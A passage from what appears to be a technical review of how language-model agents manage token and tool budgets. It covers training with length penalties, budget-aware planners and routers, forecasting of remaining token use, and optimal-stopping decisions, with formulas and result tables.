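Training can also build a fixed budget into a model without stating it. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to solve mathematics problems with a limit on average response length across all prompts. This is an expected-cost limit, so short answers to easy problems leave more tokens for hard ones. Lamb and colleagues' budgets instead apply to each run.

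If $L$ is the length of a response and $B$ the budget, LACONIC gives the response the score

$$r-\lambda\max\Big(\frac{L}{B}-1,\ 0\Big),$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer. Primal-dual training adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ according to the average length of each batch of responses. The standard method would also give a bonus to responses shorter than $B$. When the researchers tried that, responses became extremely short, so they removed the bonus. Short responses still count in the average that moves the multiplier, and once the average stays within the budget, the penalty fades away.

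Training with the penalty and a budget of 2,000 tokens shortened one model's responses by 52% and reduced its average accuracy on four sets of problems from 51.1% to 50.3%. Ordinary training without the penalty, with the same maximum length of about 4,000 tokens, shortened responses by 33% and reduced accuracy to 48.4%. The penalty therefore added a useful saving, but one smaller than the full 52%.

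The average response on these tests was still 2,462 tokens, well above 2,000. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, it was 3,976. A model that learns to meet an average limit on one mix of problems may exceed it on a harder mix, as with the pendulum's starting positions. Changing a LACONIC model's budget also requires retraining it.

### What small models show about frontier agents

Lamb and colleagues show that a model can learn to adapt its work to a stated budget, using only a simple score and a countdown in text. The method does not depend on the model's size, and developers of much larger models already use related scores. According to Lamb and colleagues, the team behind Kimi K3 used a step-shaped penalty to train a separate version for each level of effort, then trained one model to imitate them all.

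It is less clear how much a frontier agent would gain. The untrained Qwen models used their countdown poorly, but stronger models may start out better. GPT-5 nano, for example, complied more often than GPT-4.1 mini with the same kind of prompt. The tasks were also short, and the largest token budget was 5,186, about a quarter of the minimum that Anthropic accepts for a Claude task. An agent that works for hours has to divide its budget among many subtasks without knowing at the start how much each will need, and a small pacing error has longer to build up.

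The accounting was also simpler than a real bill. Each agent managed one resource, and the token budgets covered only the text it generated, not the context it reread on every turn. The prompts included specific advice, such as combining several calls in one turn, and the researchers did not test the training without that advice. Even after training, no agent complied every time, so a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

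### Steering the agent from outside

A separate program can check each action before the agent takes it, which works even with a model that the developer cannot retrain. Liu, Tian and colleagues built such a planner, called INTENT, for the priced tools described earlier. When the agent proposes a call, INTENT uses a trained language model to imagine the rest of the plan as if every call would give the agent what it wanted. Another trained model then estimates the chance $\rho_k$ that each call will really do so. If the agent retries until a call works, it needs $1/\rho_k$ tries on average. INTENT therefore allows the proposed call if the remaining budget $b$ covers its price and

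$$\gamma\sum_k\frac{c_k}{\rho_k}\le b ,$$

where $c_k$ is the price of call $k$ in the plan and $\gamma$ sets the degree of caution. Otherwise it blocks the call and shows the agent the imagined plan with its weak points, so that the agent can think of a cheaper one.

Suppose 50 units remain and the plan has two calls, one for 10 units with a 50% chance of working and one for 20 units with an 80% chance. With $\gamma=1$, the estimate is $20+25=45$, so INTENT allows the plan. If the second call had only a 50% chance, the estimate would be 60 and INTENT would block the plan, although the listed prices would still total 30.

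The table compares INTENT with the prompt that gives prices and spending, and with a version of BATS. Token use is relative to an agent that has no cost information.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | Within budget | Tokens | GPT-5 nano: solved | Within budget | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 30.9% | 67.2% | 0.56 | 48.5% | 87.6% | 0.76 |
| BATS | 53.0% | 100% | 4.13 | 52.8% | 100% | 5.76 |
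| INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 1.70 | 76.0% | 100% | 2.40 |

The 100% figures follow from the design, since these methods block any call the agent cannot pay for. The number of tasks solved is more meaningful, and INTENT solved the most on both models. But the budget covered only the tools, and INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the prompt alone, which would matter if tokens came out of the same budget. Tool prices were also random and unrelated to quality, so a cheap substitute was often available.

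INTENT also checks a plan's average cost against a strict limit. A call with a 50% chance of working takes two tries on average, but a quarter of the time it takes more. INTENT would then stop the agent from overspending, but the agent might be unable to pay for the last step of its plan. A larger $\gamma$ guards against this but also rules out some plans that would have worked.

Tree search uses the remaining budget to decide which line of work to pursue, instead of approving or blocking a single plan. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, store several partial solutions to a question as branches of a tree. After each step, the same language model that does the work also rates how much progress the step made, which updates the branch's value $V$. The program then picks the next branch to extend with a probability proportional to

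$$V^{1/r},$$

where $r$ is the share of the budget that remains. (With separate budgets for tool calls and tokens, $r$ is the smaller of the two shares.) If two branches have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the better one has a 67% chance of selection at the start, 80% when half the budget is left and 94% when a quarter is left. The search thus begins broadly and narrows as the budget runs down. If the tool calls run out before any branch has produced an answer, the program makes the model answer from the best branch so far.

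On four sets of questions that require several searches, this method gave an exactly correct answer 33.8% of the time with 5 tool calls. Majority voting over independent attempts reached 33.4% with 20 calls, using the same 20-billion-parameter model. Majority voting is a weak baseline at small budgets, since 5 calls may not be enough for even a few complete attempts. The researchers also tested the method's parts separately, which gives better evidence about the role of the budget. With 10 calls, a tree that chose its branches at random scored 21.5%, below the 26.8% of majority voting. Adding the ratings of progress raised the tree's score to 30.9%, and adding the exponent $1/r$ raised it to 38.8%.

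Li, Deng and colleagues also prove that the search will produce an answer with high probability if the budget is large enough. This theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments, because it does not show that the answer will be correct and the required budget can be enormous. If branch values range from 0.1 to 1, the exponent can reach 5 and there are up to 10 branches, the proof assumes only a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right branch at each step. The guarantee for a three-step path then requires a budget of more than three million steps.

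When the choice is between models, a router can manage the budget. *SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) divides a budget over a conversation of up to four turns by sending each message either to a model with 8 billion parameters or to one with 70 billion that costs ten times as much per token. The router sees the conversation and the remaining budget, and learns to save money for later turns. It learns from recorded conversations that had no budgets. *SeqRoute* replays each one under five hypothetical budgets and adds a penalty where the money would have run out. This is valid because the budget affects neither what the user writes nor what a given model replies.

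The router ran out of money in fewer than 1% of conversations, compared with more than 31.8% for one that copied the recorded choices. This is largely because running out carries a 5-point penalty, while a conversation can earn at most 4 points for quality, 1 per turn. The router should therefore avoid running out even if quality drops considerably. The task is also much simpler than that of an agent with dozens of tools. It has only two choices and four turns, and a language model simulated the user's follow-up questions.

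## Can an agent forecast how much more it will need?

A planner that knows the odds of every outcome can calculate its cost-to-go, but a language-model agent has to estimate it, and an estimate of the average is often not enough. The robot that may find its door closed has a cost-to-go of 4 units, but each run uses either 2 or 10. With 5 units left, it has a 75% chance of finishing, and it would need 10 to raise that chance to at least 90%. To forecast its chance of finishing on a given budget, or the budget it needs for a given chance, an agent has to estimate the distribution of the amount it will still use, or at least a range and the probability that the true amount falls inside it.

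The distribution depends on what the agent does next. A coding agent may open three more files or thirty, and it may retry a failing test once or ten times, so forecasting its remaining resource use partly means predicting its behaviour. The amount an agent will use can also differ from the amount it would need to succeed. For example, an agent stuck on a repair beyond its ability may use two million more tokens, although no amount would be enough.

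### Why estimates made in advance are poor

Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. Runs of the same problem differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, though the highest total among the four runs was typically about twice the lowest. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more on average than the one that used the fewest. Problems that used more tokens also varied more from run to run.

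Human judgements of difficulty only weakly predict this variation. Experts had estimated how long each repair would take a professional developer, and the rank correlation between these estimates and token use was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Among the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Agents solved no more problems in the runs that used the most tokens than in runs with moderate use. They viewed and edited the same files again much more often in those runs, and nobody can predict this repetition from a bug report.

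Rereading makes the total more sensitive to such detours. The agent in the introduction's example reads 2.95 million tokens over 50 calls. If it needs 60 calls, or 20% more, it reads 4.14 million tokens, or 40% more. A forecast that assumed 50 calls would then be 1.19 million input tokens too low.

Bai and colleagues also asked each model to predict its own token use before starting. The agent could inspect the repository and run its tests, but it had to give an estimate for each stage of the work instead of a repair. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so the predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation. Models generally predicted their input tokens less well than their output tokens, but Kimi K2 was an exception and had the highest input correlation, 0.38. The researchers averaged token use over the four runs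 of each problem, so chance differences between runs probably explain only part of the weak correlation.

Every model's predictions were also too low, particularly for input tokens, where they stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached the millions. The prompt included a worked example totaling about 1.27 million tokens, which might have biased the answers. When the example was removed, the two models that still followed the instructions underestimated even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. One possible cause is that models count each piece of text once, even though later calls will read it again.

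Making the estimate also uses tokens. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many tokens on the estimate as on the task itself, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task.

### Asking the agent after every turn

An agent has much more information about a task once it has started work. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether this improves its forecasts. They first record an agent's whole run, including how much of the budget each turn uses. They then replay the record up to the end of each turn, tell the same model how much it has used and what the limit is, and ask whether it can still finish. The model answers with a range for how much more it will need or with the word "impossible". A run of $T$ turns yields $T-1$ forecasts, which the researchers compare with what happened next. Because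 the questions come after the run is over, they don't affect it, whereas forecasts made during a live run could use some of its budget and change its course.

The test covered five models in four environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets on a small grid, within 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, it answers questions that need several searches, within 3,500 tokens. In SWE-bench, it has up to 160 turns per repair. In Warehouse, it runs a firm that orders and sells goods, with separate limits on money, time and storage space, and with real demand figures from a US electronics distributor. For SWE-bench, the researchers counted only new tokens, not the history that the agent rereads, so the forecasts exclude a large part of the token use that Bai and colleagues' models had to predict.

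If the run succeeded and its true remaining cost was $R$, a range from $l$ to $h$ scores

$$S=\begin{cases}\max\Big(0,\ 1-\dfrac{h-l}{R}\Big) & \text{if } l\le R\le h,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An answer of "impossible" scores 0 on such a run. Suppose the agent will use 1,000 more tokens. A range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A range of 900 to 990 scores 0 because it misses the true value, and a range of 500 to 1,500 scores 0 because its width equals the true value.

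The table gives the share of tasks each model solved and the share of its forecasts on successful runs whose range contained the amount actually used. Warehouse has no success rate because the agent's goal is to earn as much as it can. There, the researchers asked whether the run would reach a chosen amount of cash within chosen limits.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
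| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% / 30.3% | 75.8% / 23.1% | 56.2% / 46.4% | – / 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% / 22.3% | 71.1% / 36.5% | 51.6% / 45.1% | – / 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% / 23.2% | 53.9% / 20.7% | 39.1% / 8.8% | – / 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% / 44.3% | 68.0% / 21.4% | 35.2% / 36.0% | – / 24.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% / 6.5% | 35.2% / 0.0% | 7.0% / 10.8% | – / 17.3% |

Only one of these 20 coverage figures reaches 50%, but there is no target to compare them with. The prompt specified a range "as tight as possible" that still covered the true value, and did not specify how certain the model should be. Higher coverage does not necessarily give a better score either. Suppose the remaining token use is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 1,500 tokens. A range of 600 to 1,500 covers 90% of cases but scores only 0.14 on average. The best range is about 965 to 1,500,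 which scores 0.30 and covers 54%. A model that knew the odds perfectly and aimed for the highest score would therefore miss nearly half the time.

Lin and colleagues conclude that forecasting is a separate skill from doing the task, citing a weak correlation of about 0.35. They attach this number to three different pairs of measures. Recalculating from their published results gives 0.44 for success and coverage, 0.45 for success and the ability to tell feasible runs from impossible ones, and 0.33 for coverage and that same ability. The published figure therefore most likely describes the last pair, the two forecasting measures. The correlation between success and coverage depends entirely on Qwen3, which did badly at both. Among the other four models it is about −0.06, which supports the conclusion better than the published figure does.

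### Optimism and late alarms

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the forecasts were too low more often than too high. Gemini and Qwen3 were the most optimistic, while the two Claude models came closest to erring equally often in each direction. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Models were also systematically overconfident about their own success in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), which asked them for their chance of success before a task and, on SWE-bench, again after every tool call. They were still better than chance at telling which tasks they could do.

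Agents were also slow to recognise failure. In Lin and colleagues' test, models on runs that eventually failed still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget. This share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Some of this delay is unavoidable when the model can answer only "possible" or "impossible". If 70% of similar-looking runs succeed, "possible" is the best answer for all of them, including the 30% that fail. A probability would show the doubt earlier. But the Sokoban results suggest that some models also miss clear signs of failure. Gemini answered "impossible" at some point in 53 of its 78 failed runs, and gave only one false alarm in 389 forecasts on successful runs. Opus gave no false alarms, but answered "impossible" in only 9 of its 56 failed runs. The comparison is rough, because each model judged its own runs and some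 failures may be easier to spot than others.

More evidence does not always improve an agent's judgement. When Lin and colleagues included later turns as well as the first, Gemini's score for telling feasible from impossible runs rose by 21.9 points on Sokoban, while Qwen3's fell by 12.5 points on SWE-bench. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) likewise found that agents distinguished success from failure better before starting the work than in a standard review afterwards. Seeing a proposed solution did not help them judge whether it was correct, and may have made them overconfident.

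### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to forecast on easier Sokoban puzzles with a single box. They first trained it on 794 examples with correct answers, which were either "impossible" or a range around the amount actually still needed. This raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that the model already had the ability and only needed to learn how to express it. However, the low starting point exaggerates the gain, because half of the test cases were impossible and always answering "impossible" would have scored 50%.

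Learning to give good ranges was harder. In the next table, the first column shows how wide the ranges in the training examples were, and the error is the median distance between the midpoint of the predicted range and the true amount. The last column gives the average score under the researchers' reinforcement learning rule, which awards 1.8 times $S$ when success is possible and 0.2 for correctly answering "impossible" when it is not.

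| Training | Coverage | Error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 65.5% | 0.021 |
| Ranges of ±10% | 26.3% | 45.1% | 0.277 |
| Ranges of ±10%, then reinforcement learning | 27.9% | 38.9% | 0.289 |
| Ranges of ±30% | 37.4% | 53.9% | 0.210 |
| Ranges of ±30%, then reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 28.2% | 0.264 |
| Ranges of ±500 tokens | 84.7% | 67.9% | 0.087 |
| Ranges of ±1,000 tokens | 89.5% | 169.5% | 0.087 |

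The maximum coverage of 47% in Lin and colleagues' summary applies only to reasonably precise ranges. The model could cover many more cases by giving wider ones. The last two rows score 0.087, almost exactly what the model would get from its "impossible" answers alone, so its wide ranges added practically nothing. The highest score went to a model that covered only 28% of cases. Raising coverage towards 90% therefore brought little reward in reinforcement learning with this score.

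Results also differed greatly between tasks. The same small model reached 56.7% coverage on Search-R1, with an error of 8.8%, and 78.5% when forecasting money on Warehouse, with an error of 16.1%. On SWE-bench, the trained model judged feasibility correctly only 28.9% of the time and gave no range that the researchers could score. Two other small models trained on Sokoban never gave a range that contained the true amount. When Lin and colleagues moved trained models to a different task, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their score. Reinforcement learning without the worked answers failed because the model learned either to answer "impossible" every time or to give answers in an invalid format. Apparently, a model can learn the form of a forecast quickly but has to learn separately how much each kind of task typically uses.

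### Forecasting from outside

Researchers can also train a separate program on recorded runs to forecast how many tokens an agent will use. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this with decision trees, which predict a number by applying a series of simple tests to the run. It uses the text of the task and the record so far, including the size of recent calls, failed commands, unfinished to-do items and the number of calls without progress. It forecasts all the tokens the provider will count until the run ends, including reread context, whether or not the agent succeeds.

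The method divides a run into segments of one or more calls. For a segment $A$ with $n_A$ calls, let $L_A$ be the length of the input at its start, $C_A$ the tokens it uses and $g_A$ the context it adds. If every call read only the starting input, the segment would use $n_AL_A$ tokens. The rest is the *residual*,

$$b_A=C_A-n_AL_A ,$$

which covers the model's output and the context growth within the segment. When segment $B$ follows $A$, each of its calls also rereads what $A$ added, so the residual of the two together is

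$$b_{AB}=b_A+b_B+n_B\,g_A .$$

Suppose $A$ has 4 calls, starts with 10,000 tokens of input, uses 60,000 and adds 8,000 to the context. Its residual is $60{,}000-4\times10{,}000=20{,}000$. Segment $B$ then starts with 18,000 tokens. If it has 5 calls and uses 110,000, its residual is $110{,}000-5\times18{,}000=20{,}000$. Together they have a residual of

$$20{,}000+20{,}000+5\times8{,}000=80{,}000 .$$

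As a check, nine calls at 10,000 tokens each plus 80,000 make 170,000, which is the sum of 60,000 and 110,000.

This identity holds for every run by arithmetic, and it shows how errors spread. If $A$ adds 9,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the five calls in $B$ read 5,000 more tokens in total. If $B$ needs a sixth call, that call reads at least 18,000. The program therefore predicts the number of calls, the context growth and the residual separately for the next segment and for the rest of the run, and combines them with the formula. Training weights errors in context growth in proportion to the number of later calls they affect. The program also forecasts the total directly, and a final model combines and corrects the two forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.4, the direct forecast was more accurate before the run started, and the segment-based forecast was more accurate once the agent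 had completed some calls.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the program on 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models. They compared it with three methods designed to predict the length of a single response and with self-prediction in the style of Bai and colleagues. For each combination of task collection, model and stage of the run, they compared the program's error with the lowest error among the other methods. The program's error was on average 2.2% larger for predictions made before the run started and 27.8% smaller for those made after completed calls.

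The table shows the average error on SWE-bench Verified, in thousands of tokens. The last column in each group comes from a forecaster that predicts the median of the same model's past runs, whatever the task.

| Agent | Before the run: TokenCast | Self-forecast | Median of past runs | After completed calls: TokenCast | Self-forecast | Median of past runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 | 152 | 179 | 80 | 126 | 130 |
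| Claude Opus 4.6 | 151 | 139 | 171 | 89 | 122 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 | 164 | 193 | 70 | 132 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 213 | 195 | 232 | 106 | 158 | 177 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 192 | 221 | 284 | 124 | 173 | 198 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 272 | 265 | 302 | 152 | 214 | 218 |

Before the run, the agents' forecasts were better than the outside program's in three cases and worse in the other three, even though the agents could inspect the files and the program had only the task description and basic settings. For forecasts made after completed calls, the program did better in every case, and GPT-5.4's own forecasts were only 3% better than using the median of past runs.

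The absolute error falls during a run partly because less remains to predict. For GPT-5.4, the program's relative error fell only slightly, from 30.3% of average use before the run to 27.9% of average remaining use after completed calls. The error of the agent's own forecasts rose from 32.0% to 44.0% on the same measure. The program's advantage therefore comes mainly from maintaining its relative accuracy during the run while the agent's declines. Relative errors also varied widely between tasks. Before the run, they were 63.9% for GPT-5.4 on Search-R1 but only 4.2% on questions about very long documents, where the document's known length accounts for most of the use.

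Two recorded runs show the program adjusting its forecast after setbacks and progress. In the first, GPT-5.4 had to repair a scientific Python library. The forecast started at 195,000 tokens and rose to 282,000 when an attempt to reproduce the bug failed because of a missing software feature. It fell to 252,000 after the agent found a workaround and its checks passed. The final total was 243,000, of which the agent used 92,000 after the checks had passed, to inspect its changes and prepare the submission. In the second run, Qwen3.8-27B answered a question about a long document in its first call but could not save the answer because the file already existed. Each further call required rereading about 130,000 tokens, so the forecast rose from 526,000 to 835,000. The final total was 787,000.

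### Making a range mean what it claims

The outside program also predicts a range for each task's token use that should contain the true value 90% of the time. It first estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles, then corrects them using tasks it was not trained on. Suppose the first ranges contain the true value in 80 of 100 such tasks, and widening every range by 50,000 tokens at each end would raise this to 90. The program then widens all its later ranges by the same amount. This adjustment, called *calibration*, gives the right coverage on new tasks only if they resemble the ones used for the adjustment.

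Ouyang and colleagues checked the ranges on repeated runs of 48 tasks by GPT-5.4, and asked the model itself for the same two percentiles.

| Forecast | Coverage before the run | Width | Coverage after completed calls | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCast | 82.0% | 753,000 | 91.2% | 379,000 |
| Self-forecast | 52.7% | 354,000 | 77.0% | 232,000 |

The ranges the program predicted before the run contained the actual token use less often than the intended 90%. Chance may explain part of the shortfall, because there were only 48 tasks and runs of the same task tend to use similar numbers of tokens. The ranges are also wide. A user who sees a range 753,000 tokens wide learns something about the worst case but little about how many tokens the run is likely to use.

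The comparison favours the outside program, because the researchers calibrated its ranges but not the agent's. They could have widened the agent's ranges in the same way. Since agents tend to guess too low, it would probably be better to move the upper end further than the lower end. The self-forecasts might still be less useful, because the correction widens every range by the same amount, including those that were already right.

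Ouyang and colleagues judged coverage and width together with the *interval score*, for which lower is better. For a 90% range, it adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the true amount falls outside it. In the earlier example, where token use is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 1,500, the range with the lowest expected score is 550 to 1,450, which covers exactly 90% of cases. Training a model on this score would reward it for reporting the percentiles it actually estimates, unlike training on the score that Lin and colleagues used. On average over the four forecasting stages, the outside program's interval score was 32.0% lower than that of the self-forecasts.

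### Which forecast to use

The simplest forecast is *linear extrapolation*, which assumes that each remaining step will use as much of the resource as the average step so far. Lin and colleagues compared it with the agents' own forecasts on Warehouse. The agents usually predicted their use of storage space better than extrapolation did, especially early in the run. For money, the results were mixed, and extrapolation often did about as well. Extrapolation suits Warehouse because the number of turns is fixed, so the only unknown is how much each turn will use.

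Token use is harder to extrapolate. In the 50-call example, the agent has read 190,000 tokens after 10 calls, or 19,000 per call. Extrapolation predicts 760,000 for the other 40 calls, even with the correct number of calls. The true total for those calls is 2.76 million, because each call reads more than the one before. A forecaster who knows that the next call will read 30,000 tokens and that each call adds 2,000 gets the exact answer. Neither *BAGEN* nor *TokenCast* tests extrapolation on token use, so it is unclear how much of an outside forecaster's advantage could be matched by a simple formula that accounts for growing context.

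An outside program also needs records of similar work. When Ouyang and colleagues applied theirs to a new type of task without retraining, the error of its forecasts after completed calls was 47% larger than that of the agent's own. Once it had 20 tasks of the new type to learn from, its error was 15% smaller than the agent's. The program also forecast poorly when the software that runs the agent changed. On SWE-bench-style and other tasks run with different agent software from the kind it was trained on, its forecasts after completed calls were barely better than the median of past runs, and its forecasts before the run were slightly worse. An organisation that repeats the same kind of work can collect the necessary records quickly. For unfamiliar work, the agent's own estimate may be the best one available, though it tends to be too low.

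The outside program is also fast. In a typical SWE-bench run, updating its forecast after every call took 33 milliseconds in total. Asking GPT-5.4 for a new estimate after every call could use more tokens than the work itself.

A model's internal activity may contain information about the length of its response that its stated estimates leave out. *How Much is Left?* (2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It trained a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network, to estimate how many tokens remained in a response. On ordinary-language data, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of a statistical baseline's. When the model wrote "Wait", as it often does before reconsidering an answer, the predicted length rose by more than 70 tokens on average. In one test, pushing the model's internal state along the direction the probe had found made its responses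 longer, and pushing it the other way made them shorter.

This helps predict the length of one response, which is a small part of an agent's total cost. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, 99% of the tokens were input. The number of later calls depends on test results and files the agent has not yet seen, so even a perfect reading of its current state would leave much of the remaining cost uncertain.

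## What should an agent do with an uncertain forecast?

An agent with an exact model of its task does not need a separate forecast of how much it will use. When the remaining budget is part of the state, the value function gives the best average result the agent can achieve with each amount it might have left, taking into account every way the run could go. In the retry example, the best chance of success is 0.88 with 4 units and 0.928 with 5, so an agent that wants a 90% chance can tell that it needs 5 units. It can also tell that a sixth would add only about 3 percentage points.

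Nobody can calculate these values for a language-model agent, and a forecast provides only part of the missing information. If an agent predicts that a repair will take 200,000 more tokens, it still needs to determine whether the repair is worth that many and whether it could do the repair another way with 50,000.

### How forecasts and policies affect each other

The amount an agent needs depends on its policy, and a forecast can change that policy. Suppose a forecaster learns from runs of the retry example in which the agent has no budget limit and always makes the 3-unit thorough attempt. It will predict that the task takes at least 3 units. This is accurate for those runs, but an agent with 2 units left that trusts the forecast will give up, even though two basic attempts would give it a 64% chance of success.

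Lin and colleagues scored their forecasts on runs that agents had completed without a budget constraint, so the scores may not hold for agents working under a cap. One way to find out would be to vary the cap at random. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes this for reasoning within a single response. Researchers would assign different token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and estimate

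$$p(\text{correct}\mid \mathrm{do}(B=b),\ \text{model},\ \text{problem}),$$

where "do" means that the researchers set the budget themselves. Comparing runs that happened to be long with runs that happened to be short would be misleading, because hard problems tend to produce runs that are both long and unsuccessful.

*PORA* (2026) compares two reasoning allowances starting from the same state, with the same policy in control afterwards, so any systematic difference in the results comes from the allowance. But the comparison is valid only for that later policy. *Policy iteration*, a standard reinforcement learning method, addresses this by repeatedly evaluating the alternatives under the current policy and then improving the policy.

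### Deciding whether to continue

Suppose success is worth 10 units and has a probability of 0.3, and the whole task takes 4 units. Committing all 4 at the start yields $0.3\times10-4=-1$ on average, so the agent should decline. But if it can tell after 1 unit whether the run is on track, it can spend that unit and then spend 3 more only if things look good. This yields

$$-1+0.3\times(10-3)=1.1 .$$

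The task is therefore worth starting, even though it is not worth committing to.

Deciding when to quit as information arrives is an *optimal stopping* problem. Let $x$ be the agent's situation, $b$ its remaining budget, $G(x)$ the value of the best result it could deliver now, and $\lambda$ the value of a saved unit elsewhere. The value of the best plan is

$$W(x,b)=\max\Big\{G(x),\ \max_{a:\,c(x,a)\le b}\Big(-\lambda c(x,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[W(x',\,b-c(x,a))\big]\Big)\Big\}.$$

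The agent stops if $G(x)$ is the larger term. The actions $a$ include continuing with the current method and switching to one that uses fewer resources.

In the example, the early look saves 3 units in the 70% of runs that are off track, which raises the plan's expected value by 2.1, from −1 to 1.1. If the look used an extra 0.5 units instead of being part of the work, the agent should still take it unless the chance of success was above about 0.83. If the look is unreliable, and the agent continues 90% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, the expected value is $-1+0.3\times0.9\times7-0.7\times0.2\times3=0.47$.

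Past spending should affect the agent's decision only through the remaining budget and what the agent has learned. Suppose that success is worth 10 and that, after the agent spends the first unit, the chance of success is 0.35. Spending 3 more units has an expected net value of $0.35 \times 10 - 3 = 0.5$, so the agent should continue, although it will probably fail. The break-even probability is 0.3, the remaining spending required divided by the value of success. An alarm that stops a run whenever failure is more likely than success would stop this one too early.

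An agent can also learn from its failures. In the retry example, every attempt has the same chance of success however many have failed. Suppose instead that the agent cannot do half of all tasks, and that a basic attempt at any other task succeeds with probability 0.4. After $n$ failures, the probability that the agent can do the task is $0.6^n/(1+0.6^n)$. If success is worth 10 and each attempt costs 0.5, a fourth attempt has an expected return of 0.71, but a fifth has an expected return of only 0.46, which is less than it costs. The agent should therefore stop after four failures, even if it has budget left.

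When several tasks share a budget, an agent can use tokens saved on one for the others. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) treats a series of problems under a shared token budget as a knapsack problem. It trains a model to predict how many tokens each problem will take before solving it, and to skip problems that are not worth attempting. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) instead uses a fixed penalty per token, with no hard limit, to decide when a model should stop reasoning and answer. The value of stopping is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the penalty for each token used. A stopping rule trained directly on this value learns to suit one penalty. This is a reason to keep the forecast separate from the stopping rule, because a user can then apply a different penalty to the same estimates of correctness and token use.

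### The value of more computation

Researchers studied the same trade-off long before language models, under the name *metareasoning*, or reasoning about how much to reason. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* uses a one-step version of an approach that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991. The agent values another unit of computation at the expected improvement in its decision minus a penalty for using the unit, and it continues as long as this value is positive.

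Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop too soon. In the example worth 1.1, the first unit of work earns nothing by itself, so an agent using a one-step rule expects a net loss of 1 and never starts. It has to consider what it could do after the first unit. According to *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Hansen and Zilberstein solved this problem for single decisions in 2001, using dynamic programming to look further ahead. Their method uses a record of how an algorithm's answers usually improve with time. It determines whether to continue and whether checking the quality of the current answer is worth the time.

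A token budget is much like a deadline. *Learning a Decision Rule for Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992) studies a planner that monitors a task of uncertain length so that it can adjust or abandon the task if it cannot finish in time. Hansen and Cohen treat monitoring as a sequential decision problem, in which the best rule depends on the task's likely duration, its running cost and the reward for meeting the deadline.

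Deciding how long to reason also takes time, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. Practical systems avoid an infinite regress by using an approximation at some level. For a language-model agent, the approximation could be a small forecasting program or a fixed schedule of checks, such as one every five calls.

### Giving the agent the odds

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a language model can make these trade-offs when it knows the relevant probabilities. In the simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its eventual winnings by $\gamma$, or commit to a box and end the game. If one box has a probability above $\gamma$ of containing the prize, the agent should commit to it, because it can never win more than $\gamma$ after a check.

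Ding and colleagues say checking the most likely box is optimal in all other cases, but there are exceptions. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and $\gamma=0.6$, committing immediately wins 0.5 on average, while checking first wins at most 0.48. Their rule is still a useful standard. Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before it acts, played 100 games and matched the rule in 23% without the probabilities and 94% with them. Its average winnings rose from 0.476 to 0.625, compared with 0.649 for the rule. With reasoning switched off, the model matched the rule in only 20% of games, even with the probabilities.

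More realistic tasks require estimating the odds, and the gains there were much smaller. In one task, the model could answer factual questions from memory or retrieve text first. Retrieval multiplied the reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The model's stated confidence in its memory was unreliable, so Ding and colleagues adjusted it using results on other questions, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. Giving the model the adjusted confidence raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293.

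In another task, an agent had to write code to load a data file without knowing the file's format. It could test its assumptions before running the code, but testing and running the code each reduced the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that always tested first, whatever the relative sizes of these penalties. When a small program supplied probabilities for each format, based on the file's name, the trained agent adapted its choice to the penalties. Its reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for ordinary training.

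These tasks have discounts instead of a budget, which makes the decision easier. Earlier actions reduce the value of every remaining option by the same proportion, so they do not affect which option is best. Under a hard budget, earlier actions can leave too little of the budget for an option.

### Switching methods and asking for more

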